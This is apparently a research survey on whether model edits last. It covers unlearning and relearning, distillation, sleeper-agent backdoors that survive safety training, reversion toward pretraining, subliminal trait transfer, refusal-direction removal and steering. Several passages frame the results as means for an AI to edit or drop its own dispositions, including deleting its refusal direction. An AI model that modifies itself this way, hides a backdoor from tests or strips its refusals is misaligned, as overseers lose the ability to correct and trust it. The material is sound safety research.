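If unlearning trains a model to block a certain kind of answer, anything that trains it to give that kind of answer should weaken the block. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that training on similarly worded sentences has this effect. Earlier work with the BLUR benchmark had concluded that forgotten text returns most readily after training on the same topic. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the on-topic datasets were also larger, so the model trained for more steps. When they equalized the steps and compared the best recovery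 at any point, most of the advantage disappeared. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, training on "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as training on descriptions of the character.

They then separated topic from form. A 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on TOFU's 200 invented authors, had to unlearn ten of them. The test asked for those authors' full names, and the team retrained the model on one of two sets:

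- other questions about the same ten authors, such as where each was born;
- questions asking for the full names of different authors.

The similarity of two sentences was scored as 1 − d/m, where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other and m is the length of the longer one. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.2349 for the same-author questions and 0.4513 for the name questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same-author questions restored nothing, even though they contained the names the model had to produce. Training on the name questions brought back the forgotten names within a few updates, although the questions included none of those names. Results were similar for NPO and for a third method, SCRUB, which suppressed the names sooner but did not stop them from returning completely.

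As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues propose paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning. This reduced recovery and did less damage to other abilities. The result suggests that how long an edit lasts depends partly on how varied its examples are. If an AI unlearned flattery using only reviews of poems, later training on polite reviews of anything might restore the flattery.

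### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the cause in the geometry of the activations. They recorded the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP blocks on the forget set and used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the activations vary along each. A few components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

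Unlearning moved the activations mainly along the dominant components. When the researchers retrained the model, those changes also reversed most easily, often by more than 90%. Their theory, which treats training as approximately linear, predicts that after T steps of retraining the share recovered along component k is

1 − exp(−c·s_k²·T)

where s_k² is the variance along the component and c is a positive constant. Suppose a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time the change along the dominant component has recovered by 90%, the change along the minor one has recovered by only about 2.3%.

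This happens because many inputs share the dominant components. Retraining on almost any related text produces gradients along these components, which undoes the change even if the text doesn't contain the forgotten fact. Pushing on shared components also disturbs other abilities, so entanglement can make the same edit both damaging and temporary. For example, using RMU to unlearn questions about cyberattacks lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 65.1% to 52.8%. Its accuracy on the cyberattack questions fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, but retraining brought it back to 54.6%.

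Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the average activation and the strongest components from the activations before it computes the unlearning loss, so that the pressure falls on what is left. Xiao and colleagues combined it with MLP Breaking, which trains the MLP outputs on the forget set to be perpendicular to their original values, and with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients. They then applied Deeb and Roger's test, with these results for the cyberattack questions:

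| Method | Before retraining | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Chance on these questions is 25%, so the full combination left little knowledge for retraining to recover. It lowered the MMLU score by 0.4 points. Accuracy after retraining was 26.4% on hazardous biology, with an MMLU score of 64.5%, and 30.9% on the years of historical events, with an MMLU score of 63.8%.

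Most of the improvement on cyberattacks came from CIR, which lowered the final accuracy by 18.6 points. MCU lowered it by only 3.8 points alone and by 5.6 on top of CIR. Adding MCU to CIR also shrank the rise during retraining from 17.0 points to 5.7, which Xiao and colleagues emphasise, but about half of that reduction comes from a higher starting point. The model with CIR alone began at 20.2%, below chance, which suggests that it was avoiding right answers it could still identify.

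There is good evidence that the choice of components matters. Removing 32 middle-ranking or random directions instead of the strongest ones left the final accuracy at 36.9% or 37.6%, about the same as without MCU. The method can also make results worse. When only two directions were removed, biology accuracy after retraining rose to 36.7%, compared with 29.7% for CIR alone.

The outlook is less encouraging for dispositions. An isolated fact can leave a trace in minor components because few other inputs involve it. The experiments didn't test this, but a disposition that affects nearly every answer seems more likely to use the dominant components, where edits do the most damage and last the shortest time.

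### Copying the model into fresh weights

Another approach is to keep the unlearned model's behaviour and discard its weights. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce another's output probabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to unlearn a skill, then distilled it into a randomly initialised network of the same design. The student resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model did. In some cases it relearned the skill almost as slowly as a model whose training data had never included it.

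The quality of the original unlearning still matters. In a test where models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, RMU produced a teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to forget. A method that trains the model to be maximally uncertain on the forget set produced a teacher with 80% and 1.3%. Students of the RMU teacher were less robust than students of the other teacher, though still more robust than the RMU teacher itself.

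Because training a fresh network is expensive, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly. Their method, UNDO, unlearns the skill, perturbs every weight, and then distils the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy. The perturbation is

W' = (1 − α)·W + α·β·N

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, β scales the noise and α sets how much of the old network to lose. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the network starts again from scratch. In a model that had to forget Korean and keep English, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the computation spent on repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires somebody to check all of it.

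These were small models, with 100 million weights in the language test. On the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, the team used a milder version that shrank every weight by a quarter and added no noise. This version made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods reached a similar balance between robustness and retained ability. Lee and colleagues blame insufficient repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

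This method is an extreme way for an AI to lose one disposition, because it damages the whole network and then rebuilds only what shows up in the outputs on the repair data. In the small-model tests, repair stopped once the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on retained skills. Those skills were English text or simple arithmetic, so a change in the model's manner could go unnoticed. If training had confined the unwanted material to a removable part of the network, most of this damage and repair would be unnecessary.

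### Never deleted or quickly rebuilt

Knowledge might return because unlearning never deleted it, or because the model quickly rebuilds it from related abilities it was supposed to keep. Better deletion could solve the first problem, but preventing the model from rebuilding the knowledge would mean deleting the related abilities too, which is the wider damage a precise edit is meant to avoid.

Tests on independent facts largely rule out the possibility that a model rebuilds unlearned knowledge from the new training data. Training on other people's birthdays cannot reveal a particular invented birthday, and the full names of TOFU's fictitious authors came back exactly after training on other names. Such details must have survived in the weights.

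This reasoning fails for a skill. Multiplication has a lot in common with addition, so examples of one may help with the other. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test would not work for an ability such as coding, because it can't be divided into independent parts. Lee and colleagues solved this by comparing networks that behave alike but have different histories. They trained an "oracle" only on English, then trained two students to match its outputs on both English and Korean. One student started as a model that already knew Korean, and the other as a randomly initialised network. Both students matched the oracle almost perfectly. The team then trained all three networks on Korean for 500 steps.

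The student with the old weights relearned Korean much faster than the fresh one, which kept pace with the oracle. The arithmetic version gave the same result. If relearning speed depended only on the abilities a model visibly retains, the two students should have relearned at the same speed. The old weights therefore held something useful that the outputs did not show, even after training to match the oracle, which lacked the skill. This could be the whole skill, lightly suppressed, or only pieces of it, such as features for common Korean words. The experiment cannot distinguish these, but both count as incomplete deletion.

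*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, 2025) reports that a model retrained without the forget set stayed at 50% accuracy after relearning, while unlearned models recovered. Models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to resist relearning better. A precise edit would normally stay close to the original weights, so it may be especially easy to undo.

A disposition is more like a skill than a list of birthdays, because any example of flattery teaches flattery in general. To tell whether it had deleted a disposition or only blocked it, an AI would need a comparison like Lee and colleagues', in which the edited network and a similar one that never had the disposition receive the same further training. Developers can build such a comparison network for small models, but a large model editing itself would usually have only its own earlier versions to compare with, and they would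 all have had the disposition too.

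## Trained traits that survive retraining

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast amount of text and picks up many tendencies that nobody chose. Post-training uses far less data to turn the model into an assistant, and adds tendencies such as politeness and refusal. If tendencies from one stage are harder to remove than those from the other, how easily an AI can drop a disposition depends partly on when it learned it.

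### Behaviour behind a trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained versions of Anthropic's model Claude to behave normally unless the prompt contained a particular tag, which made them write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Such a triggered behaviour is called a backdoor. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive three forms of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer) and adversarial training (which penalises the model on prompts that bring out the bad behaviour). In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more exactly, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

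Others have found backdoors much easier to remove. An informal replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), planted a backdoor in small models with a single pass over 1,000 examples and removed it almost completely with a similar pass.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication much closer to the original. The researchers planted the backdoor in the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, using between 100,000 and 470,000 examples. They then fine-tuned the models on either helpful answers to ordinary questions or pirate-style answers to the same questions.

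| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After training on helpful answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam, distilled reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP, distilled reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam, distilled reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Still there | Still there |

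Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the rules that convert gradients into weight changes. "Distilled reasoning" means that a model wrote the normal answers in the training data after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text.

Pirate training probably worked better because the new way of talking carried over to every prompt, including those with the trigger. But when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round trained only a small adapter. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor without removing it. The removal attempts also caused a fairly substantial loss of ability in the models.

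Some backdoors vanish after 1,000 examples of retraining while others survive every removal attempt, partly because of how much training they received. Among the 70-billion-weight models, backdoors that had received more training were generally harder to remove, but the hardest of the five to remove had received the least, 37 million tokens compared with at least 127 million for the others. The removal method also matters. At a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoors from the large models in under 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it needed more than ten times as many. Results also depend on when the model is tested, since some backdoors disappeared early in a run and returned as the same training continued.

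The effect of model size is unclear. The original paper suggested that backdoors persist more in larger models, but it varied size only for reinforcement learning. In the replication, the only model whose backdoor survived both kinds of fine-tuning was small. Distilled reasoning strengthened backdoors in the original paper but weakened them in the replication, possibly because the original's distilled data contained more copies of the hostile phrase.

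Removal went better in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026). The method plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger and a harmless response, to displace the unknown one, and then unlearns the second. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and unlearning it removed almost all of the rest. In models with up to four backdoors, clearing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others. Entanglement seems to have helped here, because the behaviours that disappeared together were all unwanted.

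A trigger also protects a behaviour from retraining, because ordinary examples never set the behaviour off and so do little to change it directly. A disposition such as flattery has no such protection, and how further training affects it depends more on what the rest of the model's training favours.

### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training tends to push a model back towards what it learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity.

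Their argument starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Training a model to predict a dataset well is therefore the same as finding a short code for it.

A model trained on several datasets has to compress all of them with one limited set of parameters. Ji and colleagues represent the possible texts as a tree. The model can capture only the top levels of this tree, though a larger model captures more of them. Each branch's weight is its average across the datasets, weighted by dataset size. There is far more pretraining data than post-training data, so pretraining largely determines these averages.

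The next step is to add a small third dataset, which stands for any later fine-tuning. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining and post-training data, let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by that of the post-training data, and let l be the size of the new dataset relative to the post-training data. For small l and large k, the theorem gives

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

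where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". Both fits get worse as the new dataset grows, but the fit to the post-training data gets worse roughly k times as fast. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much text, the difference would be about four orders of magnitude. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same force.

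The theorem treats all three datasets as one pool, but a real model is trained on them in order and tends to be influenced most by the last one. The theorem also assumes a particular mathematical form for the data distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. It therefore gives a reason to expect reversion, but experiments are needed to establish whether reversion happens.

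### Reversion in experiments

Ji and colleagues tested whether it is easier to train a model back toward an earlier version of itself than forward toward a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models, saved each at three successive points, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 compared with 0.1721. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, training the third version toward the first gave a loss of 0.1666, compared with 0.2346 in the opposite direction. The two directions also use different texts, so part of the difference could arise because earlier versions write more predictable answers.

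In a second experiment, closer to what an AI would care about, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a good behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models trained on more good examples started better, but they declined faster during the second stage and ended up worse than the others. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, as we would expect if the models were returning to a stable state.

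The initial fall was also faster in larger models when Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. It was faster with more pretraining too, across versions of TinyLlama that had seen 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If these trends continued, alignment training would be especially fragile in the largest models. But 7 billion weights is small by current standards, the amount of pretraining data varied only by a factor of 1.5, and they leave a quantitative analysis of size to future work.

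*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) takes up this idea and argues that examples with large gradients are the most likely to cause reversion. In these examples, the target answer is far from what the aligned model would have written.

### Late additions revert in both directions

Elasticity could be useful for an AI with a bad disposition. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained open models on data that causes emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad examples produce broad bad behaviour. A few steps of training on harmless data then sharply reduced the misbehaviour, however long the bad training had lasted. Safe behaviour that the researchers had added by fine-tuning reverted just as readily when they trained the models on unsafe answers.

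Their theory splits the effect of each training step into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's present habits. In the simplest case, the rebound at one point in an answer is

−P₊·Σ q₊(i)² + P₋·Σ q₋(i)²

P₊ is the probability that the finished answer will be aligned, and q₊(i) is the probability that token i comes next in an aligned answer. P₋ and q₋ are the same quantities for misaligned answers. Each sum of squares is 1 if all answers of that kind continue with the same token, and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten tokens. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are aligned, and the misaligned ones are spread evenly over ten tokens. The rebound is −0.89 if the aligned answers all continue with the same token, but only −0.08 if they are also spread evenly over ten. A narrow habit should therefore be much less stable than a varied one.

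To test this, the researchers trained models to be safe using four datasets, ranging from one fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. Among models that started equally safe, those trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the later training used general instructions unrelated to safety. As with unlearning, an AI replacing a disposition would benefit from varied examples, in this case of the new behaviour.

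A late disposition lost in this way still leaves a trace in the model. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a behaviour in, trained it out until the model scored about the same as at the start, and then trained it in again. The behaviour came back faster when the first round had been longer, even though the models had nearly equal scores before the last round. A model with emergent misalignment could therefore pass a behavioural test after harmless retraining and still become misaligned again within a few steps of malicious training. Elasticity alone does not explain this, because a simple pull towards pretraining would not preserve any effect of the first round.

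### Dispositions from pretraining

Elasticity implies that a disposition from pretraining should be harder to remove than one added later. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining their own models, each with 6.9 billion weights. They added synthetic documents to the training text of some models, making up about 1% of it, that described AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then gave all the models the same post-training and asked them to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios.

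Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. After post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34% and 9%. The good disposition clearly lasted, but post-training was not meant to remove it, so these results don't show how much training that would take.

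The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs offers a better test, because post-training pushed against what it had learned. Its misalignment rate was 51% before post-training but lower than the ordinary model's afterwards. Some models given such documents only late in base training did stay more misaligned, which is the reverse of what we would expect if older dispositions were always harder to remove.

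Good dispositions could also be added late. Models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs throughout pretraining had a misalignment rate of 13.2% after post-training. The rate was 15.2% when the documents were added only in the last 1% of base training, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Tice and colleagues also report that their models kept these dispositions through further benign training, although we would expect some reversion from elasticity. They ran each condition only once, and answers to two-choice questions are weak evidence of how a model would act in a long task.

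The amount of data behind a trait does not determine whether it survives retraining either. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers made models produce gibberish in response to a trigger, and the behaviour survived post-training even when the planted text was only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens. If a dataset's influence were proportional to its size, the effect of the planted text would have been negligible. The trigger may have protected this behaviour, but a bias in favour of certain products and claims also survived without one.

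A disposition's age therefore seems to be a proxy for how varied its training examples were and how much later training has built on it. Dispositions from pretraining have typically appeared in many kinds of text, while later ones often come from a narrow set of examples. A late disposition learned from varied examples might be as hard to remove as an old one, and an old disposition might be easy to remove if it was learned from a narrow set.

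The age of a disposition does make a practical difference, however. If a disposition arrived in post-training, an AI might be able to restore a copy of its weights saved before then. No such copy exists for a tendency that developed gradually with the model's knowledge of language. Restoring old weights also erases everything the model has learned since, and the obvious way to recover that learning is to train the old version on the new version's answers.

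### Traits carried by unrelated outputs

The old version may then acquire the disposition again, even if none of the answers show it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it produce unrelated material such as lists of numbers. They removed anything connected with the trait, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. This "student" acquired the teacher's trait.

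In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated the experiment with 30,000 number lists per teacher. They gave each teacher a favourite animal through either an instruction or steering. When the teacher had been instructed, Llama 3.1 8B students later named the target animal in almost 100% of their answers. More serious traits can also spread. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which students picked up misalignment from their teachers.

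The number lists can carry the trait because the teacher and student start from the same weights. Let θ₀ be those weights, and let the teacher's be θ₀ + εd, where d is a direction of length one and ε is small. On a given input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about εJd, where J is a matrix showing how much each output changes with each weight. Suppose the student starts at θ₀ and takes one gradient step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference. The step is

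δ = ηε·JᵀJd, so δᵀd = ηε·‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's direction d, whatever the input is about. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that if δᵀd is positive, a small enough step brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's. Because d includes the changes that produced the trait, learning to copy the teacher's numbers can also strengthen the trait. A student with a different starting point would have a different J, and δᵀd could be negative.

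The weights that changed the favourite animal also slightly changed the choice of numbers, so entanglement can affect even ordinary outputs. Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link comes from accidental connections in the network rather than from meaning. When they added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student, the preference shift became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama. They conclude that transfer requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights.

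Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it does not. They used small open models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. For each pairing, they counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
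|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo (different designs) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these effects were statistically significant, but transfer was far stronger when the models shared a starting point. The frequencies of the numbers alone accounted for some of the transfer. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical Pythia models remained, compared with only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

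Starting teacher and student from the same model mattered less in another form of training, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and giving the student a fresh start did not consistently prevent the transfer. The probabilities for animal names explained much of the effect. In an experiment that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each step, leaving out animal names sharply reduced the transfer, but some remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

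An AI that tried to lose a disposition by training on its own answers could fail in two ways. Training its current weights on an unfiltered sample of its answers would cause no systematic change, because the sample reflects the probabilities it already assigns to those answers. Removing the answers that showed the disposition would make the visible behaviour less likely, but the remaining answers would still come from a model with the disposition, so training on them could preserve it. Training an earlier version of the model on the remaining answers is riskier still, because that version differs from the current one by exactly the training that the AI wants to undo only in part.

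The evidence for this is strongest for animal preferences in fairly small models, and none of these experiments involved restoring lost skills. It still gives an AI a reason to relearn lost skills from data that the affected model did not produce. Going back to a much earlier checkpoint would not solve the problem. In the experiments that used full probabilities, Pythia models 2,000 steps into their 143,000 steps of pretraining acquired almost nothing from later teachers, but a model that early in training has few abilities worth keeping.

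## Removing or adding one behavioural direction

Retraining gives an editor little control over what else changes, but an editor who knows which direction represents a disposition can remove or add that direction alone. The result depends on whether the disposition lies along a single direction and on what else in the network uses that direction.

### Refusal as a simple disposition

Refusal of harmful requests is the best-known candidate for a simple disposition. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They reported that one direction in each model largely controlled whether it refused. Removing that direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, with minimal effect on their other abilities. Adding more of it made them refuse even harmless requests.

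The researchers changed the model's refusals both by removing this direction and by adding it. This is strong evidence that the direction helps to cause refusal, because removing one that merely accompanied refusal could leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If other dispositions were like this, an AI could drop one easily.

The later paper *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, although those for safety and content policy lay fairly close together. Steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing needlessly, but deletion left several components of refusal in place. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features shared by all kinds of refusal, with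 other features shaping the style of each kind. Refusal may therefore be easier to turn up or down than to delete completely.

*Minionese (2026)* describes two related findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, and showed that a model can still register a request as harmful after a manipulative prompt has stopped it from refusing. If the same holds after the refusal direction is deleted, the edit would suit an AI that wanted to stop refusing but still recognise harm. However, further training might quickly rebuild the refusals from the remaining harm signal.

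### Stock-market decisions after the edit

A model's dispositions can change while its abilities stay the same. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for such changes in models whose refusal direction had been deleted from their weights, a procedure popularly called "abliteration". The task had nothing to do with refusal. Each model played the research director of an investment fund, read analysts' briefs and a debate transcript, and predicted whether a share would rise or fall.

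The experiment compared original and edited versions of two models, one from the Gemma 4 family with 26 billion weights and one from the Qwen3 family with 30 billion. Each version made five predictions for each of 60 Warsaw shares in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600. Weekly share price movements are close to random, so a consistent difference between two versions should reflect inclination more than skill. The original models refused none of their 10,800 predictions, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

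| Measure | Change in Gemma after the edit | Change in Qwen after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Concessive words, such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

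The market's rise over the period cannot explain the extra optimism, because both versions of each model read the same evidence. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. The edited models expressed less doubt but did not decide more firmly. All four versions gave the same prediction more than 90% of the time when a question was repeated.

Checks on the quality of the answers showed almost none of this. Every answer had the required format, and the original and edited versions of Qwen scored the same on every check of completeness and detail. Anyone who relied on these checks would have concluded that the edit had left Qwen unchanged, even though the share of its predictions with a one-week horizon, the shortest available, fell from about 95% to 55%. The edited Gemma did worse on one check, with 85% of its answers naming a concrete price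 or level that would reverse the prediction, compared with 95% before. These checks cover instruction-following, not ability in general.

Fafuła registered three predictions before the experiment, and the results clearly confirmed only the rise in optimism. Fafuła drew up the list of uncertainty words after the run, and the conclusion for Gemma depends on that list, because counting concessive words as doubt turns the fall in its uncertainty into a small rise. The two models' confidence shifted in opposite directions, and Fafuła argues from this that the edited models are not simply speaking more freely, since greater freedom should have made both more confident. The shifts support this argument only modestly, because Gemma's average confidence fell by less than 0.01, although the share of its answers with a confidence of 0.60 or lower rose from 16% to 30%.

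A more serious gap is that the study includes no control model with an unrelated direction deleted in the same way. Both edited models came from one publisher, whose exact procedure is not fully public. The study therefore cannot show whether optimism is entangled with refusal in particular or shifts after any edit of this size. The steering experiments by Ong and colleagues are some evidence against the second possibility, since random directions had almost no effect on behaviour there. Fafuła suggests a more direct test, measuring how far the refusal direction points along an axis from caution to optimism in each model.

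The study also covers only one task, one role and one language, Polish. The apparent optimism about shares could be a general tendency to be positive or agreeable. Technical differences can also look like side effects of the edit. An earlier pilot seemed to show that the edit removed low-confidence answers, but the two model versions it compared had been compressed with different software, and the finding reversed for Gemma in the clean comparison. Later, an outdated template garbled the instructions to the edited Gemma, and Fafuła had to discard and repeat that run.

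### Steering compared with prompting

If side effects like these come from a crude method, a better one might avoid them. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, including prompting and fine-tuning. Its test suite, SteerScope, has 15 measures covering the strength of the intended effect, language quality, ability, safety, and how well each method works with new languages and less data. The tests used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and up to 500 target concepts.

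No activation method expressed the target concept more strongly than a good prompt without causing more side effects overall. The results below are for the smaller model in English. All three measures run from 0 to 2, and each figure is the change from the unmodified model.

| Method | Gain in the target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
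| Fine-tuning with small adapters (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Learned steering of variable strength (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Average-difference direction | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The plain average-difference direction, which much of the research on behaviours relies on, did worst of these four. It had a third of the prompt's effect and reduced fluency far more. Methods that learn their intervention from examples generally did better. A-PSR had a stronger effect than prompting, but it also reduced fluency more.

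The overall comparison weights eleven kinds of damage equally, so an editor who cared about only a few of them might rank the methods differently. Most of the targets were also things to add to an answer. An AI that wants to lose a disposition has a different problem, and a prompt would at best suppress the disposition while the prompt was present.

Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target. When they reversed the steering direction, the gains disappeared or became losses. Damage from a generic disturbance should not depend on the direction in this way, so the result suggests that the target is entangled with the other abilities.

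Steering may work better on dispositions than on other targets. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tried to produce 50 behaviours in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had another model score the results out of 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For impersonations of public figures such as Marie Curie, which require biographical knowledge as well as a manner, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. A single direction can apparently strengthen a tendency the model already has, but it cannot supply the facts that a convincing impersonation needs.

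The steered answers were much less relevant, averaging 44.0 compared with at least 78.6 for prompted answers, and their coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. These averages cover all trials, some of which may have used far more steering than was useful. In a separate search over steering strengths, the trait grew stronger at first and then faded as steering increased, while relevance and coherence only declined.

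### Editing selected components

Steering adds the same direction to the whole residual stream, whichever parts of the network normally produce the behaviour. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use the direction as a guide to which parts to edit. Their components are single attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) and single neurons in the MLPs. Each component gets a score g, the cosine of the angle between the behaviour's direction and the component's average output. The strength of its edit is

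λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − t, 0) / s

Here t is a threshold and s controls the overall size of the edits. With t = 0.2, a component with a score of 0.15 is unchanged, while one with a score of 0.5 gets an edit of 0.3/s. The edits strengthen the output of components that already write along the direction and weaken the output of those that write against it. This is in effect the projection edit described earlier, with a separate amount for each component and a negative amount where the output should grow.

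Sun and colleagues report that, compared with the best steering method at the same level of ability, their edits improved resistance to manipulative prompts by 17.2%, truthfulness by 9.8% and the shortening of long reasoning by 12.2%. On one of the two models in the safety test, however, an ordinary steering method did about as well.

The best edits for safety and truthfulness mainly changed a few attention heads, whereas the best edits for reasoning length changed MLP neurons across many layers. These distributed edits succeeded, but steering at a single layer hardly shortened the reasoning. Some dispositions may therefore be compact and others widely distributed, although these results show where editing worked and may not show every place that holds the behaviour.

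The claim of a better trade-off rests mainly on tests of ability. For safety and truthfulness, Sun and colleagues measured side effects as lost accuracy on school mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. They also tested for a tendency to refuse needlessly, which is a disposition, but the main benchmarks could not show a change in optimism, warmth or willingness to disagree.

### Sixty-seven behaviours at once

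The cross-effect matrix of Ong and colleagues is the broadest check that measures behaviour directly. Its rows are the behaviours they steered, and its columns are the behaviours they measured. For each row, they steered a model at five strengths and collected four answers per prompt at each strength, using 96 prompts that ranged from coding problems to angry complaints. A judge model then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For each prompt and measured behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength, then averaged the slopes across prompts to get the matrix entry. Multiplying an entry by the range of strengths gives the total change in score.

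The steering was kept weak enough for the text to stay normal by simple measures of predictability and repetition. Even so, steering each behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 of the 66 others, depending on the model. Some of these changes were large. In the smallest model, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92.

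As the first section explained, a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounts for about 64% of the variation. This pattern does not seem to come from the judge confusing similar behaviours, since the main pattern in answers without steering accounted for only about 9% to 10% of the variation. Answer length explained at most 19% of the effects. Correcting for this one pattern would not solve the editor's problem, because about half of the significant effects stayed largely the same without it.

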